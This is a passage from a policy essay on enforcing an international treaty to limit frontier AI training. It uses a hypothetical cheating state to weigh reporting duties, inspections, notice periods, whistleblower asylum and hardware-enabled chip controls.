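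Mechanisms that don't depend on a change of government could work faster. OpenAI extended its monitoring of training runs within months of an outside review, although it had invited the reviewers. Rival governments can also act while the signer is still in power. But the Soviet Union took six years to give up the Krasnoyarsk radar after American satellites found it, even though the rule was clear and the evidence was a physical structure.

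### A signatory that plans to cheat

A hypothetical middle-sized country, Arvenia, joins a treaty that requires members to report every training run above 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Its government signs to look responsible and to keep buying chips, but plans one secret run above that threshold at a military laboratory. The laboratory installs 5,000 chips, which would cost about $156 million at 2025 prices. The site draws around 7 megawatts, so satellites may well miss it. The run takes 58 days and ends ten months after Arvenia joined.

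Arvenia has a fairly free press and independent judges. The treaty has a jurisdiction clause, and Arvenia's parliament passes the necessary statute in year two. Every January a minister signs a return stating that the country has nothing to report. The government loses an election in year six.

| Lever | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigners and insiders | Can ask what the laboratory is for; an engineer who answers risks prison | Can compare the returns with budgets and chip imports, and publish a leak | Can read files that the new government opens |
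| Arvenia's own courts | Cannot act, because there is no statute yet | Can order the release of records | Can try the minister over a false return, unless a time limit has expired |
| Foreign governments in court | Could seek an order to stop the run and keep the logs, if they suspected anything | Probably still arguing about jurisdiction | May have a judgment |
| Rival governments out of court | Can ask where 5,000 chips went and request an inspection | Can withhold new chips or offer a deal | Have little reason to pursue an old model, but can act if the programme continues |

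By the end of the first year the model exists, and someone may have copied it. The only means of enforcement that could have stopped it are an engineer revealing the training run or a rival asking about the chips before the run ends. After that, enforcement can still expose the breach, punish the officials and prevent a second run.

The value of each also declines as methods improve. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the computing power needed to reach a given ability has been falling about threefold a year. At that pace, 185 chips could train an equivalent model in the same 58 days three years later. The trend may not last ten years, but if it did, a single chip could do the job in about five days, and a hobbyist could reproduce the model by the time a court ruled against Arvenia in year ten.

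The yearly return is Arvenia's weak point. If the treaty had required only a single declaration on joining, the government would have lied once, before the run started. Because a return is due every year, the government has to lie at least five times before it loses office. Each lie needs a signature from somebody who may be new to the job and unwilling to risk prison for a predecessor's secret. If each return had a 5 percent chance of exposure, independently of the others, the chance of exposure over five returns would be 23 percent.

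If Arvenia had signed a summit declaration instead, judges would probably have had nothing to apply and ministers would have had no returns to sign. Campaigners could still have quoted the text. Rivals could still have withheld chips, but they could have done that without any promise from Arvenia.

### Should sincere governments accept the signature?

If other members suspected from the start that Arvenia was insincere, many scholars of international law would tell them not to worry too much. Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes argued in the 1990s that states mostly comply with their treaties without any threat of punishment. On this view, most breaches come from vague wording, lack of capacity or changed circumstances, so the remedy is consultation and technical help.

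Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the good record is misleading because states choose which treaties to make. They give the analogy of a school board member who supports spending cuts and is delighted that her district's orchestras, which now rehearse far less, make about as many mistakes as those in a rival district that kept its funding. Her orchestras may have switched to easier pieces.

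"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" calls a treaty deep if it moves states far from what they would have done without it. In the paper's example, two countries start with tariffs of 100 percent, and each gains by cheating if the other complies. A treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 percent survives if a cheater faces two periods of retaliation. Even a threat of permanent retaliation cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. Deeper agreements create a stronger temptation to cheat, so they need heavier punishment.

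Perfect compliance with a text as vague as the Bletchley Declaration therefore does not show that the text constrained anyone. A ban on training the most profitable or militarily useful models would require much larger changes in behavior. The consultation approach works worst with members like Arvenia, because technical help would only teach it what inspectors look for.

False assurance is the more serious danger, because a treaty signed in bad faith can leave other countries less safe. Suppose there is a 30 percent chance that a country will secretly train a dangerous model, and that its neighbours' intelligence services would catch half of such attempts. The chance of an undetected model is then 15 percent. If the country signs a treaty without changing its plans, and its neighbours relax so much that they would catch only a quarter of attempts, the chance rises to 22.5 percent.

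An AI treaty may also attract more insincere signers than human rights treaties do. Nielsen and Simmons found almost no sign that governments gained aid or trade by ratifying those treaties. But under the draft agreement on superintelligence, only members could own or operate chips that might lead to superintelligence if left unsupervised. Access to those chips is a large reward for joining, and the other members could take it away, a form of leverage that campaigners against torture never had.

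The case for accepting Arvenia's signature is that others can use it later. Outside the treaty, Arvenia would not have to file reports or admit inspectors. A reforming government in year six would have no broken promise to investigate, and a judge would have no rule to apply. Early commitments can also produce evidence that nobody could collect afterwards. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) argues that if the major powers began tracking the location of all AI chips now, a secret data centre would become much less likely. A government that submitted honest records before it had anything to hide would find it harder to explain missing chips later.

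Downs and his colleagues suggest admitting only states that will rarely need to cheat and letting them agree on stricter terms. They concede that nobody knows whether states have to choose between strict terms and broad membership. Poirier and Hoffman found some evidence that they do, since treaties tended to have weaker effects when more countries had negotiated them. This may be because large forums weaken a text until everyone can accept it, but it may also be because they take on harder problems.

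A small agreement among sincere governments could leave out Arvenia, but it could hardly leave out the United States or China, even if members doubted their motives. The draft agreement estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Negotiators could instead let any country join a basic tier that requires reports, and give chips and other benefits only to countries that have passed inspections. Sincere governments are better off accepting doubtful signatures on those terms than refusing them, as long as they keep watching the signers as closely as before. They should refuse a signature if legislatures would treat it as a reason to cut the intelligence budget.

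### Terms that a cheating government would dislike

A precise duty helps anyone who might invoke the promise, but precise limits on AI go out of date. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) compares proposals to regulate models above limits ranging from 10<sup>21</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations. It recommends a treaty under which AI safety institutes would audit models above the limit, along with their developers' security and governance, and could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. If such a limit stayed fixed for two years while methods became three times as efficient each year, developers could legally build models that would have needed nine times the permitted computing power when it was set.

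Proposals for how often to revise the limit range from every couple of months to once a year, and Fauchet expects any standard to need review within a year or two. How the limit is revised matters as much as how often. If every change requires consensus, an insincere member can make the treaty ineffective just by withholding agreement. A limit that falls on a fixed schedule unless the members vote to stop it would force such a member to argue openly for a looser rule.

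Domestic legislation gives national courts a rule to apply, so members could refuse to accept a ratification until the statute was in force. The draft agreement would require each member to set up an agency and punish forbidden research under its own law. It would also void any contract that stopped staff from reporting violations, and require members to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Arvenia's engineers are the people most likely to expose the run in time, and asylum would probably matter more to them than anything a court could do, though they would first have to get out of the country.

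Public reports give campaigners something to quote. Wang and colleagues, who scored companies on their White House pledges, recommend that companies disclose how they keep their promises in a form that others can verify. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain frontier development in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. A treaty could require members to publish the date and size of each training run without revealing its methods. But reports alone do little to constrain a government that doesn't mind being caught. Poirier and Hoffman found no detectable benefit from transparency procedures, and Downs and colleagues argue that transparency matters mainly for the reaction it provokes.

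A jurisdiction clause would let other members take Arvenia to court, but the United States and China would probably refuse one, and a final judgment takes years. The draft agreement relies on a faster political procedure. A government accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. Inspectors could enter a suspected site within 24 hours of a decision by the treaty's executive council.

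However, the council must decide by consensus, and its first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own laboratories. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of that treaty's council vote against it. But a good rule doesn't guarantee that anyone will use it, since no member requested such an inspection in the treaty's first 25 years.

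A long notice period helps less than it seems to. If the levers have an illustrative 5 percent chance of working each year, the four months' notice that Finke recommends gives them a 2 percent chance of working before a government leaves, and the twelve months in the draft agreement on superintelligence gives them 5 percent. The draft's requirement that a departing state surrender its large chip clusters or make them permanently unusable is more important. Arvenia could refuse, but everyone would see the refusal.

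Finke also proposes that the whole agreement run for five years, with a possible two-year extension. That would let members correct a bad rule, but five years is about half the time between Chile's ratification and the Pinochet rulings. The treaty would therefore need to state that inspections and penalties for earlier breaches continue after it expires.

If consequences are automatic, nobody has to start a confrontation to impose them. Under world trade rules before 1995, a country that lost a dispute could block the ruling. Since then, rulings and permission to retaliate have gone through unless every member objects. The United States later avoided this by appealing to a body that it had left without members, so negotiators have to look for any remaining step that one government can block.

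Downs and colleagues describe a more encouraging example from shipping. From 1954 to 1978, an international limit on oil discharges from tankers at sea had little effect, and tankers discharged at least three times the legal amount. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, which made much of the discharge unnecessary. Ports could turn away or detain a ship without the right certificate, and a day's detention cost its operator about $20,000. Compliance became almost perfect, because officials could check for a tank far more easily than for a spill at night.

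The nearest equivalent for AI is to build the rule into the equipment. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* considers chips that enforce agreed rules as well as proving compliance. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow a government's instructions unless that would breach a designated treaty. If such agents did much of a laboratory's engineering, Arvenia would have trouble getting them to hide a training run. But a government that planned to cheat would look for older chips or train agents without the restriction, so other members would still have to find out which chips and agents it was using.

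A stronger version, which the draft agreement mentions but leaves out, would make new chips stop working unless several governments regularly renewed their licences. Arvenia signed partly to keep buying chips, so it would have to admit inspectors or let its data centres shut down. Honest members could also face shutdowns if a rival withheld its approval out of spite, and hospitals and banks might depend on their data centres. Negotiators could make this less likely by letting any one of several neutral governments renew a licence after a clean inspection.
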